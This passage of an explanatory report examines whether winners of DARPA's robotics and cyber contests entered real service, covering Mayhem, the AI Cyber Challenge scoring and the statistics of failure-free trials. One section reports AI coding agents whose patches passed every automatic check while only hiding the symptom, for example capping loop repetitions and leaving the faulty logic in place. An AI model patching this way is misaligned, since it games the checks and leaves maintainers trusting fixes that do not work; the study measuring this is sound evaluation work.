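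Atkeson and colleagues argued that robots are useless for disaster recovery if humans have to rescue them, since there may be nobody at the site who can. They judged that, of the teams that tried every task, only CHIMP and WPI-CMU would have been useful or even survived both days without such help. This judgment comes from one of the two teams it favours, and it seems generous to CHIMP, whose crash on the second day forced an emergency shutdown. A robot at a real site would need both WPI-CMU's steadiness and CHIMP's ability to recover. WPI-CMU never had to show that its Atlas robot could get up, and the team thought it was too top-heavy and its arms too weak to do so reliably.

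The two runs are also weak evidence of consistency. CHIMP lost its radio link while driving, even though DARPA had scheduled full communications at the time, and crashed as a result. WPI-CMU also lost its link, for at least six minutes, but its robot happened to be standing in front of the stairs and only had to wait. WPI-CMU's robot got out of the car in all four attempts at the site and through the door in four out of five, but it had never climbed the full staircase before the Finals.

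Teams tried to improve by making operators less fearful as well as by being more cautious. After its falls, IHMC slowed down for the second day and completed all eight tasks in 50 minutes 26 seconds. But it also found that when a fall was not a disaster, its operators relaxed, and the robot walked faster and fell less often. IEEE Spectrum reported that KAIST practised outdoors without safety cables for more than a month, in wind and strong sun, because its leader, JunHo Oh, thought the cables made operators too fearful. KAIST's practice runs averaged about 30 minutes. According to Popular Science's *Robots Walking, Robots Toppling, and other Photos from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*, the winning run took 44 minutes 28 seconds, and Oh considered it one of the robot's worst days.

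IHMC's practice record suggests that even the best teams were far from reliable. The team succeeded at each task in more than 80% of attempts. If the rate were exactly 80% and the tasks were independent, a robot would complete all eight in a row only 17% of the time (0.8⁸). To complete the course half the time, it would need a success rate of about 92% on every task.

### Where the winners went

SCHAFT, a company that grew out of a University of Tokyo laboratory, scored highest in the 2013 trials but never reached the Finals. Google had just bought it, and SCHAFT gave up DARPA's funding. DARPA then added three other teams to its list of finalists, including KAIST, which had scored only eight of a possible 32 points in the trials. KAIST won the Finals eighteen months later, so its trial score was a very poor guide to how it would do. The trial rankings were a better guide for IHMC, Carnegie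 Mellon's CHIMP and NASA's RoboSimian, which finished second, third and fifth both times.

Fortune's *SoftBank Will Buy 2 Robotics Businesses From Google Parent Alphabet* (2017) reported that Alphabet had agreed that year to sell SCHAFT and Boston Dynamics to Japan's SoftBank. The SCHAFT part of the deal collapsed, reportedly because one or more employees refused to join SoftBank, and Alphabet closed the unit in 2018, according to Engadget's *Google is shutting down its SCHAFT robotics unit* (2018). VentureBeat's *Alphabet shuts down Schaft robotics team* argued that the failure was certainly not technical. That may be true of the closure, but the robot had no service record by which to judge its reliability.

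KAIST, which won the Finals, had a spin-off company, Rainbow, that was already building the university's robots at the time, according to Asia Research News. Rainbow Robotics later earned much of its income from robot arms that work alongside people. Samsung Electronics first bought a stake in January 2023 and announced at the end of 2024 that it would raise it to 35%, which made it the largest shareholder. Samsung's investment is a sign of confidence in the company and its engineers, but it isn't evidence of how DRC-Hubo would have held up in use.

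IHMC adapted its walking controller to run on different legged robots, and NASA used it on its Valkyrie humanoid to support teams in a later contest, the Space Robotics Challenge. Several other research groups also adopted the software. But IHMC concluded that robots were not yet ready for disasters, because they lacked balance, autonomy and the ability to notice problems and react to them. In the year after the Finals, the team continued working with Atlas in a laboratory with good lighting and no radio blackouts. Jerry Pratt, who led the team, later became chief technology officer of Figure, a humanoid robot company, according to *Humanoid Robots Are Coming of Age* (2023).

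Today's Atlas shares little more than a name with the 2015 robot. Fortune's *Google Reportedly Selling This High Profile Robotics Company* (2016) reported that Alphabet had a hard time making a business out of Boston Dynamics. SoftBank bought the company and later sold control of it to Hyundai. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (2026) contrasts the "hulking, halting" Atlas of 2015 with a new one that breakdances and moves irregular objects between bins while a person with a hockey stick interferes. Engineers used to write a separate algorithm for each movement, based on simplified physics. They now train a neural network on many simulations until it can control the whole body.

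### Robots at Fukushima and in factories

When the Fukushima accident that inspired the contest happened in 2011, the available robots could not have worked the plant's machinery even if they had got past the stairs and debris, according to *Darpa robotics challenge 2015 winners*. The robots that entered the reactor buildings that year were much simpler than those in the Finals. The first were PackBots, small tracked machines that US soldiers had already used in Iraq and Afghanistan. Quince, a Japanese tracked robot that could climb stairs, followed in June, but a cable fault stranded it inside in October. Engineers later built machines for particular jobs, including a small swimming robot for a flooded reactor. Another, a telescopic device, brought out the first sample of melted fuel in November 2024, weighing less than a gram.

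None of these machines was a humanoid. They were operated remotely, often through a cable, and built for a narrower job than the contest had set. Some also failed, but the PackBot had already been used in the field for years, unlike any of the prize-winning robots.

Humanoid robots have attracted more interest for factory and warehouse work than for disaster response. By December 2025, about 50 companies worldwide had each raised at least $100 million to develop them, roughly 20 in China and 15 in North America, according to a McKinsey count in Fortune (2025). This funding reflects what investors expect of humanoids, which is more than the robots have done so far.

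Agility Robotics' Digit has carried plastic totes in a Georgia warehouse under a commercial contract since 2024. Agility put the total at more than 100,000 by November 2025. Figure tested robots for about eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where they placed sheet-metal parts for welding. The company reported more than 1,250 hours of operation and 90,000 parts, and said the forearm failed more than any other part, as it had on Atlas ten years earlier. Both sets of figures come from the manufacturers and show how much the robots were used, but they don't include the number of failures or human interventions.

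Other plans are still announcements. Hyundai said in January 2026 that it would start using Atlas at its car plant in Georgia in 2028. Elon Musk said in 2022 that people could probably buy Tesla's Optimus robot within three to five years. Fortune reported that Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that made the Roomba and the PackBot, wrote in September 2025 that today's humanoids will not learn to be dexterous despite the huge sums being spent on training them.

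Fine handling was already a bottleneck in 2015. DRC-Hubo spent about 11 minutes cutting the wall and 13.5 minutes moving a plug from one socket to another, which together took more than half of its winning time. Robots walk much better now, but one that can dance may still be slow or unreliable with a plug. Atkeson and colleagues warned that although roboticists had produced many convincing videos, most robots performed poorly when somebody else controlled the test.

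### A bust or a beginning?

Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* compared the Finals with what DARPA had promised in 2012. By its count, only one of the eight original tasks was neither dropped nor made easier. Robots no longer had to get into the car, climb a ladder or connect a hose, and the staircase had four steps. Pratt had said that fallen robots would have to get up by themselves, but the final rules let people lift them.

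Robohub judged the Finals much more favorably after comparing them with the 2013 trials. In the trials, robots had up to half an hour for each task, external power and constant communication, and only three teams scored more than half of the available points. Ten teams did so in 2015, under stricter rules that also required robots to carry their own batteries. Both comparisons are fair, because the robots improved quickly while the contest remained much easier than the emergency it was supposed to represent. But Robohub went too far in concluding that robots were "ready for the real world" in limited but potentially lifesaving roles, given the broken arms and missed bugs that the teams themselves reported.

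The later claim that the contest seeded today's humanoid industry is harder to judge. Bouchard (2026), in *Physical AI*, argues that what the contest built still matters, though he writes for Robotiq, a company that sells robot grippers. Pratt's move from IHMC to Figure links the two directly, and the contest gave many engineers experience with complete humanoids. But Google bought SCHAFT and Boston Dynamics in 2013, before the Finals, and Rainbow also existed before its robot won. Money and talent were already moving into the field before the 2015 win, though the contest probably sped this up.

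Winning did not predict that a robot would enter service, just as it had not for Stanley and Boss. It was somewhat better at predicting whose techniques others would adopt. IHMC's controller spread among researchers, but DRC-Hubo's wheeled knees did not become the usual design for humanoids, and learned controllers have since replaced much of the hand-built software of 2015. The record is mixed for people and companies. Rainbow and Pratt of IHMC prospered, while SCHAFT, which had looked strongest in 2013, disappeared within five years.

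The field as a whole has matured in a direction the contest did not test. Gill Pratt expected the contest to bring forward advances, then 10 to 15 years away, in robots that could work in "hazardous, degraded conditions". Eleven years later, the clearest examples of humanoids at work repeat one task on level floors, where a technician can reach them when they stop.

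## From the Cyber Grand Challenge to the AI Cyber Challenge

Mayhem, which won the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016, came closer to becoming a fielded system than any of the winning cars or robots. Its builders turned it into a product that the Pentagon bought, though the product does only part of what Mayhem did in the contest. DARPA ran a successor, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. Its organisers gave researchers the full scoring records, which show in unusual detail why the winner won.

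### How Mayhem found and patched flaws

Carnegie Mellon professor David Brumley and two of his students founded ForAllSecure in 2012. The company built Mayhem around two methods of finding flaws. The first, fuzzing, runs a program a huge number of times on randomly altered inputs and keeps any input that reaches new code. Fuzzing is fast, but it rarely gets past a check that only one value can satisfy.

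Symbolic execution, the other method, treats the input as an unknown, like *x* in algebra. It records the condition at each branch in the program, and a solver then finds an input that meets all the conditions along a path. Suppose a program reaches its faulty code only if 3*x* = 3,021. A fuzzer that guesses 32-bit numbers at random has about one chance in 4.3 billion on each try, while a solver finds *x* = 1,007 immediately. But the number of paths can double at every branch, so 30 branches can produce about a billion paths (2³⁰). Mayhem ran the two methods side by side and passed promising inputs between them.

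Once Mayhem had an input that crashed a program, it tried to turn the crash into a proof that an attacker could take control of the program or read protected memory. To repair a flaw, it rewrote the compiled program, without the source code, to add checks around the vulnerable code. Under the contest's rules, a patch that slowed a program lost points, and installing any patch took the program out of service for a round, so Mayhem estimated whether each patch was worth deploying.

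The 2016 contest ran on a simplified operating system that DARPA had commissioned for it. According to Team Atlanta, which won the successor contest, this system offered programs only seven system calls (requests to the operating system). Linux has more than 300. The team's technical report, *ATLANTIS* (2025), called the 2016 platform "a contrived computer architecture". The simplification made symbolic execution much easier because the analysis had to model very little outside the program itself.

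Mayhem reportedly broke down partway through the final and produced little that was new in the later rounds. It still won by about 3%, because it had built up a lead and the programs it had already defended kept earning points as long as they ran. Under these scoring rules, a machine could fail late and still win, but a customer would probably not accept security software that stopped working halfway through the day.

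Mayhem, the winner of DARPA's challenge, then played against human teams at that year's DEF CON, a hacking conference whose organisers had adopted the same simplified platform so that a machine could take part. It finished last of 15 teams, although it was ahead of some human teams at times. Because only the opponents had changed, this was an early and fairly direct test of how far the win carried over to competition against people.

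### What ForAllSecure sold

The Smithsonian displayed Mayhem, as it had Stanley, but Mayhem's technology also went to customers. In 2017 the Pentagon's innovation unit hired ForAllSecure to look for flaws in military software. The Defense Department followed in 2020 with an agreement worth up to $45 million that let several parts of the armed forces use Mayhem.

The company kept the pairing of fuzzing with symbolic execution but had to rebuild much of the rest, because no customer ran the contest's operating system. The commercial Mayhem tests ordinary software, such as Linux programs, and integrates with the tools developers already use to build and check their code. Automatic repair did not carry over to the commercial product. Brumley wrote in 2019 that the company's services mostly pointed out problems, which human experts then fixed. In November 2025, Bugcrowd, which organises outside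 hackers to look for flaws in clients' software, announced that it had bought the company, by then renamed Mayhem Security.

The strictest of the four meanings of "predict" set out at the start, entry into service, is partly met. A direct descendant of the winning system went into regular use, but without the feature that had made the contest remarkable, the full cycle of finding, proving and repairing flaws without human help. The contracts show that customers thought the tool worth paying for, but they do not include figures for how many flaws it missed or how often it raised false alarms.

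The runners-up were less lasting as complete systems. The software company GrammaTech and the University of Virginia built Xandra, which came second, and GrammaTech used its methods in later research on analysing and repairing compiled programs. Shellphish, a hacking team rooted at the University of California, Santa Barbara, came third with Mechanical Phish and released its code. Few outsiders could use the whole system, which was built for one contest, but security researchers still widely use angr, the program-analysis toolkit underneath it. Shellphish returned nine years later as a finalist in the AI Cyber Challenge.

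### A contest on real software

The AI Cyber Challenge replaced the artificial platform with open-source programs that people depend on, including the network analyser Wireshark and the file-transfer tool curl. DARPA ran it with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. Unlike in the Cyber Grand Challenge, teams could use large language models. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the final using the organisers' database, the code of all seven finalists and discussions with every team.

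The final lasted about 143 hours. Each team had up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models, and nobody could intervene once the systems were running. The organisers planted 63 flaws, 40 in C programs and 23 in Java programs. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on past ones, so that the language models could not have memorised them.

A system could earn points by proving a flaw (1 to 2 points), patching it (3 to 6), judging whether a warning from another tool was genuine (0.5 to 1), or correctly linking these results in a bundle (up to 7, with an equally large penalty for a wrong link). Submissions lost up to half their value with time. The total for each challenge was then multiplied by an accuracy factor, for which Team Atlanta gives the formula

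accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

where *r* is the share of submissions that were correct. A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, one that was right half the time lost about 6%, and one at 40% lost 13%. This was a mild penalty, so teams could afford a good deal of guessing.

| Team | Final score | Accepted proofs | Accepted patches | Known trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | Silent failure on one Java project |
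| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | Stalled after the third of seven phases |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | Stalled after the fourth phase; many rejected patches |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | Many rejected patches |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | Several faults, including a wrong budget setting |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | A bug in submitting patches |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | Main scheduling machine ran out of memory |

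The numbers of proofs and patches in the table are calculated from the submission counts and accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues published. They show that the final score is a poor measure of skill at finding flaws. The team 42-b3yond-6ug proved almost as many flaws as Team Atlanta but finished sixth with about a quarter of Team Atlanta's points, mostly because a bug kept its patches from counting.

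### Why Team Atlanta won

Zhang and colleagues concluded that stability explained most of the gap in scores. Trail of Bits and Theori, which finished second and third, were competitive early on and then largely stopped scoring. A Wireshark challenge in the third phase probably triggered this. Testing it required building 47 harnesses, small programs that feed inputs to different parts of the code. Each harness took up about 20.9 gigabytes, and together they took up roughly a terabyte, which could fill a system's disks and crash it. Theori's system also seems to have kept working on challenges from the first phase when it should have cleared them away.

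These are the researchers' best guesses, because teams chose which of their records to send to the organisers. Lacrosse's collapse is better established, since the team's review traced it to the scheduling machine. By then the system had submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

Any system still running in the later phases could score easily. Wireshark, systemd and shadowsocks, three C projects used in those phases, contained 21 of the 63 planted flaws, and most of these were easy to find. The organisers had meant them to test patching and the sorting of duplicates. Team Atlanta built most of its lead in those phases. The challenges were in no deliberate order, and if the big Wireshark challenge had come last, Team Atlanta's rivals might have scored for several more phases before reaching it. The final was held only once, and the 173-point margin might have been much smaller with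 a different order.

Theori also lost points for inaccuracy. Without the penalty, it would have had about 227 points and finished ahead of Trail of Bits, which won $3 million for second place, twice Theori's prize. Theori's system could submit patches for flaws it had not proved, while Team Atlanta decided against this after a long debate. Zhang and colleagues report that most of Theori's rejected patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, so its low accuracy does not mean the whole system was weak.

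Team Atlanta built its system, Atlantis, from several independent systems that shared as little as possible, so that if one failed, the others could continue. For finding flaws in C programs, for instance, one part altered the programs heavily as they were compiled, which was powerful but risky, while another avoided such changes and relied more on language models.

Even so, Atlantis nearly failed. Hours after submitting its final version, the team found that it would skip patching any file with "fuzz" in its path. The rule was meant to leave test code alone, but the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in every project's name. The team caught the mistake a few hours before the deadline. During the contest, Atlantis also failed without warning on every challenge from the Java project POI, which held seven of the planted flaws.

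All of this happened after the finalists had completed three unscored practice rounds that mirrored the real setting. These rounds exposed many faults, and Team Atlanta says it used them to prepare for outages and exhausted quotas at the language-model providers. But they evidently did not expose enough, since systems built by some of the best security engineers in the field still ran out of disk space or memory within six days.

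### What a basic system could have scored

Zhang and colleagues ran simpler tools on the same flaws in a laboratory to separate what the techniques could do from how the systems performed in the competition. A standard fuzzer with no language model found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow strict formats and some flaws make a program hang instead of crashing.

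The researchers also tested two AI agents on patching, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent taken from Atlantis, correctly patched 31 flaws. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, patched 33.

From this they concluded that a system that reliably applied these basic techniques would have finished in the top three. They did not calculate a score for such a system, but their data make the claim plausible. Trail of Bits earned about 1.9 points per proof, 5.3 per patch and 3.4 per bundle. At those rates, a system that proved 34 flaws would have needed to patch and bundle about 17 of them to match Theori's third-place score:

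34 × 1.9 + 17 × (5.3 + 3.4) ≈ 212

The laboratory tests were much easier than the contest, however. The researchers ran the fuzzer on harnesses known to contain flaws, gave it up to six hours on each, and combined the results of three runs. The patching agents received a working proof of each flaw. In the contest, a system had to search 301 harnesses with no such hints while handling dozens of jobs at once. "Reliably" is therefore the most important word in the claim, since most finalists lacked reliability.

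MultiRetrieval fixed a flaw in Wireshark in the laboratory, but Atlantis, which contained the same agent, did not fix it in the final. Atlantis allowed 30 minutes per flaw so that it could keep up with its other work, and building Wireshark took most of that time. Another flaw, in systemd, crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that ran a proof only once threw away valid ones. The organisers ran each proof 100 times by default.

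The advanced techniques were still useful. Together the finalists found 22 of the 29 flaws that the fuzzer had missed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this largely to language models, which could read a recent code change and infer what input would trigger a flaw in it, or produce a valid PDF or spreadsheet where random changes would only have broken the file. The contest rewarded these skills but gave more points to systems that kept working.

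Members of Team Atlanta led the analysis, and a gift from the team helped pay for it, so they have an interest in showing that the best-engineered system deserved to win. But the co-authors include people from two rival teams and from the company that ran the contest, and the scores come from the organisers' database. Georgia Tech reported that the paper was a runner-up for the distinguished paper award at USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference. The paper's main conclusion is that the result came more from steady operation than from superior methods, which is less flattering to the winner than it could have been.

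### Patches that passed every check and were still wrong

The laboratory tests also exposed a problem for anyone who relies on automatic scoring, because many of the patches that passed were wrong. To pass, a patch had to compile, stop the known proof of the flaw from working and pass the project's own tests. Two experts then read the passing patches and found that 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%) were wrong.

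The usual reason is that the checks test only whether one bad input still causes a crash, not whether the flaw is gone. Some patches hid the symptom. For example, when a program never stopped, an agent would insert a fixed limit on the number of repetitions and leave the faulty logic alone. Other patches closed one route to the flaw but left another open.

Many patches removed the flaw but changed the program's behaviour in ways that its tests did not cover. One made an image library produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Another made a tool for unpacking archives rewrite links between files when it should only have checked that they were safe. A few added new flaws, such as a memory leak. In Wireshark, agents confused a packet's claimed length, which an attacker can set to anything, with its verified length.

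The best contest systems did better. Team Atlanta got 84% of its patches right and Trail of Bits 79%. None of Shellphish's patches were rejected, but it submitted only 11, each after five minutes of fuzzing. More accurate systems tended to check a patch against several proofs, fuzz the repaired program, or ask a language model to criticise the patch. Zhang and colleagues could not say how much each step helped, because they did not test the steps separately.

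Expert review also makes the process expensive. Running Claude Code on all the flaws cost about $120, and checking its patches took a person-week. Cost figures for automatic repair usually leave out this review. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) put the average cost of a task at about $152, but the teams spent roughly $355,000 in total, which works out to more than $800 for each accepted, non-duplicate result. The two figures probably measure different things, and neither includes the time a maintainer spends deciding whether to trust a patch.

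### How many real flaws did the systems find?

Because the contest used real software, the systems could also find flaws that nobody had planted. These are better evidence of usefulness than the planted ones, but the published counts differ. In August 2025, DARPA announced 18 such flaws, six in C and 12 in Java, and 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws in ten projects, and the systems had patched 12 of the 25. Neither DARPA nor Zhang and colleagues explain the difference.

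The most likely explanation is timing. DARPA published its count on the day of the awards, while Zhang and colleagues used a database that the organisers kept updating. Other early figures also changed. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the slides from the ceremony, put the number of planted flaws at 70, so the 54 that the teams found were 77% of the total. DARPA later corrected the total to 63, which raised the share found to 86%. The teams patched 43 of the 63, or 68%.

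The seven systems found these flaws collectively, and no single system found close to all of them. Team Atlanta credited Atlantis with six of DARPA's 18, including one it had found in the database program SQLite during the semi-final. Anyone who adopts a single system should expect it to find fewer flaws than all seven did together.

### Getting the systems to run elsewhere

The AI Cyber Challenge had a better start than most contests in turning entries into tools, because its rules required finalists to release their code. DARPA and ARPA-H also added $1.4 million for putting the technology to use. The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025) reports that, according to DARPA's programme manager, the money would go to teams that showed they had deployed the technology in critical infrastructure.

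Seven months after the final, releasing the code had not achieved much. In March 2026 Chin, Kim and colleagues, in *OSS-CRS*, reported that all seven systems remained "largely unusable outside their original teams". They gave three causes:

- **Duplicated infrastructure.** Every team had written its own software for tasks such as tracking spending on language models and testing patches, and each now had to maintain it alone.
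- **Dependence on the contest's cloud.** The systems expected an environment that the organisers had shut down. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage.
- **Monolithic design.** Nobody could take the fuzzer from one system and combine it with the patching agent from another without rewriting one of them.

"All seven" is somewhat too strong, because the same paper lists three finalists with later versions that run on a single machine and a fourth with instructions for doing so. Trail of Bits (2025) called its Buttercup system "production-ready" and invited people to run it on a laptop. Trail of Bits was promoting its own system, but Chin and colleagues also had something to promote, as members of the winning team presenting their own remedy. Being able to install a program shows little about its reliability, and Trail of Bits supported its claim with contest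 results, not a record of use by outsiders.

The remedy, OSS-CRS, is a framework that supplies shared components, such as spending limits and a way for systems to exchange results. It works with any project set up for OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service, which covers more than 1,000 open-source projects. Chin and colleagues moved the three flaw-finding parts of Atlantis to OSS-CRS. Each took between one and a little over four person-days, which suggests that the methods did not depend on the contest's cloud.

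They then ran the ported system on eight projects for up to 24 hours each, on one machine and with $50 of language-model credit per project. It found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them severe. By the time of writing, maintainers had fixed three, confirmed a fourth, and not yet replied about the other six.

This is the nearest thing to a direct check of Atlantis's contest result. Atlantis found real bugs in software that the contest organisers had not prepared, with far fewer resources. It is weaker evidence of reliability, because the paper does not give the number of failed runs or false alarms, and its builders ran the system themselves. They also reviewed every patch by hand before sending it to maintainers. The contest had forbidden this, but it is sensible given the error rates above.

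Maintainers have reason to want that filter. Chin and colleagues note that curl closed its bug bounty programme after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers. Developers of the video software FFmpeg complained when Google sent them valid bug reports without fixes.

Adoption has since been slow. In April 2026, OSS-CRS joined the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that Team Atlanta had by then used it to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including PHP and memcached. These are separate from the 25 real flaws from the final. The foundation also promised to provide people to check reports and patches before they reached maintainers.

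In May, the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members* (2026) listed OSS-CRS in OpenSSF's sandbox, the stage for young projects. A neutral host makes it more likely that somebody will maintain the code. But the published discoveries still come from Team Atlanta, so they do not show that OSS-CRS has become a fielded system.

### Have general AI models overtaken the contest systems?

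For patching, they probably have. In *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), Team Atlanta tested ten combinations of ordinary coding agents and frontier models from February 2026 on the 63 planted flaws. Each agent received the code, a crashing input and the crash report, and had up to three attempts. The agents used default settings, with no special instructions for security work.

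| | Flaws correctly patched (of 63) | Share of passing patches that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 2025 baseline | 33 | About 62% |
| Weakest combination, February 2026 | About 36 | About 60% |
| Best combination, February 2026 | About 45 | About 80% |

The best general agent fixed slightly more flaws than the 43 that all seven finalists combined had patched. The comparison favours the agent because it did not have to find the flaws or run continuously for six days. Team Atlanta ran each combination of model and agent software only once, because people had to read the patches, so small differences between the agents may be due to chance. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent software.

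The systems' ability to fix flaws improved faster than the reliability of their patches. The weakest combination fixed more flaws than the 2025 baseline, but its patches that passed the automatic checks were no more reliable. Even with the best combination, about a fifth of the patches that passed every check were wrong. The most common fault among the 145 wrong patches was again a change in how the program normally behaved. Team Atlanta got better results by running several agents on the same flaw and having another model choose among their patches, and three candidates worked about as well as ten.

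Specialised design may still help. *Prism* (2026) describes a system that coordinates several teams of AI agents, and reports that the system fixed 77 of 92 flaws from the contest, at least 27 percentage points more than the systems it was compared with. It also beat them on 21 harder flaws where the crash report did not mention the place that needed fixing, though it fixed only 13 of them. The 92 flaws are a larger set than the 63 from the final, so the system's 84% cannot be compared directly with the 71% of the best general agent.

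Performance at finding flaws is harder to compare because nobody has published a rerun of the whole final with current general models, under the original budgets and without human help. Zhang and colleagues point to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as a sign of how sharply bug finding improved in early 2026, and newer models have come out since. They expect stronger models to allow simpler systems, but expect fuzzers and other conventional tools to remain useful, because models can report flaws that don't exist and a crash is strong evidence that a flaw is real.

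Team Atlanta has already moved in this direction. In 2025 Atlantis used eight patching agents, six of them built by the team. Chin and colleagues chose Claude Code as the first patching tool to add to OSS-CRS, and connecting it took them about a day. The framework around it still rebuilds the program, runs the crashing input again and enforces the spending limit.

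## What a short trial can and cannot prove

Stanley, Boss, DRC-Hubo and Mayhem each won with a single run that lasted between 44 minutes and about ten hours. Some limits on what such a run can prove follow from arithmetic alone and apply to any machine.

### What a run without failures rules out

Suppose a machine has the same probability *p* of failing on every mile, and what happens on one mile does not affect the next. Its chance of covering *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies

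(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a trial has no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about three divided by the exposure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can claim only that the death rate is below about 3%. The approximation works for series of more than 30. For a shorter series of *n* runs, the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 63% for three runs. So a machine that succeeds in three runs out of three might still fail more than half the time.

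Stanley finished the 132-mile race. A car that failed once every 44 miles on average would have finished about one time in 20, so the race ruled out only failure rates worse than that. That would be a poor guarantee for a supply truck, but the race is strong evidence that the car had improved since July 2005. Stanley was then failing about once every 20 miles, and at that rate it would have finished about once in 700 attempts.

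The team's last 418 test miles were also free of failures, which makes 550 clean miles and lowers the limit to one failure per 183 miles. The lower limit assumes that the car and the terrain stayed much the same. Thrun and colleagues mention that 200 of the test miles came from one run around a looped course, where Stanley drove over the same ground repeatedly.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "95% confidence" means a car worse than the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is easy to misread this as a 95% chance that the car is good enough, but that chance also depends on how likely the car was to be good enough before the test.

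### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to deaths. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the chance of getting through a mile without a death, *R*, was 0.9999999891. For a confidence level *C* of 95%, the number of miles without a death that a driverless fleet would need is

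*n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*R*) = ln(0.05)/ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million

This distance is about two million times the length of Stanley's race. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover it. Testing for more frequent events takes much less driving: 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million. If driverless cars do kill 20% fewer people than human drivers, it would take about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not settle the question before the cars went on sale. A company can cover the distance sooner and learn the actual crash rate by putting a large fleet into service, but the public then takes part in the trial.

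Evidence from before the road test can reduce the number of miles, or increase it. Zhao and colleagues let an assessor start with one limited belief: a probability *θ* that the car already meets a strict design goal *ε*. They then make the most pessimistic assumption that fits this belief. After *n* miles without a death, the probability that the car's death rate is no worse than the human rate *p* is at least

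*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Suppose the goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets this goal needs about 69 million miles without a fatality to reach 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who starts at 50% needs about 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's figure, and one who starts at 10% needs about 476 million. RAND's figure is therefore too high when the assessor starts out confident in the car and too low when the assessor starts out doubtful.

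The 90% is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. They are less hopeful about the machine-learning software at the core of the car, because nobody can yet prove that its design is correct. But ignoring earlier evidence also has drawbacks. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn that a deliberately cautious limit can backfire when people use it in later calculations, and recommend being "candid" instead.

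### When failures cluster or conditions change

These formulas all assume that failures occur independently and at a constant rate. Stanley's race shows what can go wrong when they don't. Its laser data stalled 17 times, or once every 8 miles on average. But Thrun and colleagues report that the problem vanished after mile 37.85 and came back only once, at mile 120.66. An observer who watched only the 83 miles in between would have seen no stalls and concluded, with 95% confidence, that they happened less than once every 27 miles. The actual rate over the whole race was more than three times that limit.

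Software failures often cluster, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes several reasons. The inputs that trigger a fault tend to lie close together, so a system that enters such a region may stay there for a while. A failure can also corrupt the software's internal state and make the next one more likely. Operating conditions can also become steadily harder, as when an aircraft flies into a storm.

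Clustering reduces the information in a test. If 1,000 clean runs consist of ten batches of 100, and every run in a batch is bound to turn out the same way, there are only ten independent results. Applying the rule of three to all 1,000 runs would put the failure rate below 0.3%, but the correct limit is 26%. A safety test for a chatbot has this weakness if most of its prompts are rewordings of a few attacks.

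Salako and Zhao found that assuming runs are independent is sometimes harmless and sometimes much too optimistic. They also found cases in which a perfect record gives less confidence than a record with some failures. This can happen because a perfect record may come from a reliable system or from runs so closely linked that they amount to very few. A few isolated failures are evidence against such links.

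Evidence from a trial also weakens when the system or its surroundings change. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that software's reliability depends on its environment, so the same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate how reliable it would be in another. Repairs also weaken old evidence, since a bad fix can make the software less reliable by an unknown amount. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the software for a long time again. Strictly speaking, then, a car or an AI model that its developer updates every month never accumulates much exposure as a single system.

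### Repeated runs and scoring rules

Even when a system has a high success rate per run, its chance of succeeding every time drops quickly as the number of runs grows. A machine that succeeds in 90% of its runs has only a 35% chance of completing ten in a row (0.9¹⁰). For a 90% chance of completing ten in a row, it needs a success rate of about 99% per run. The table also shows how much the result of two runs depends on the scoring rule.

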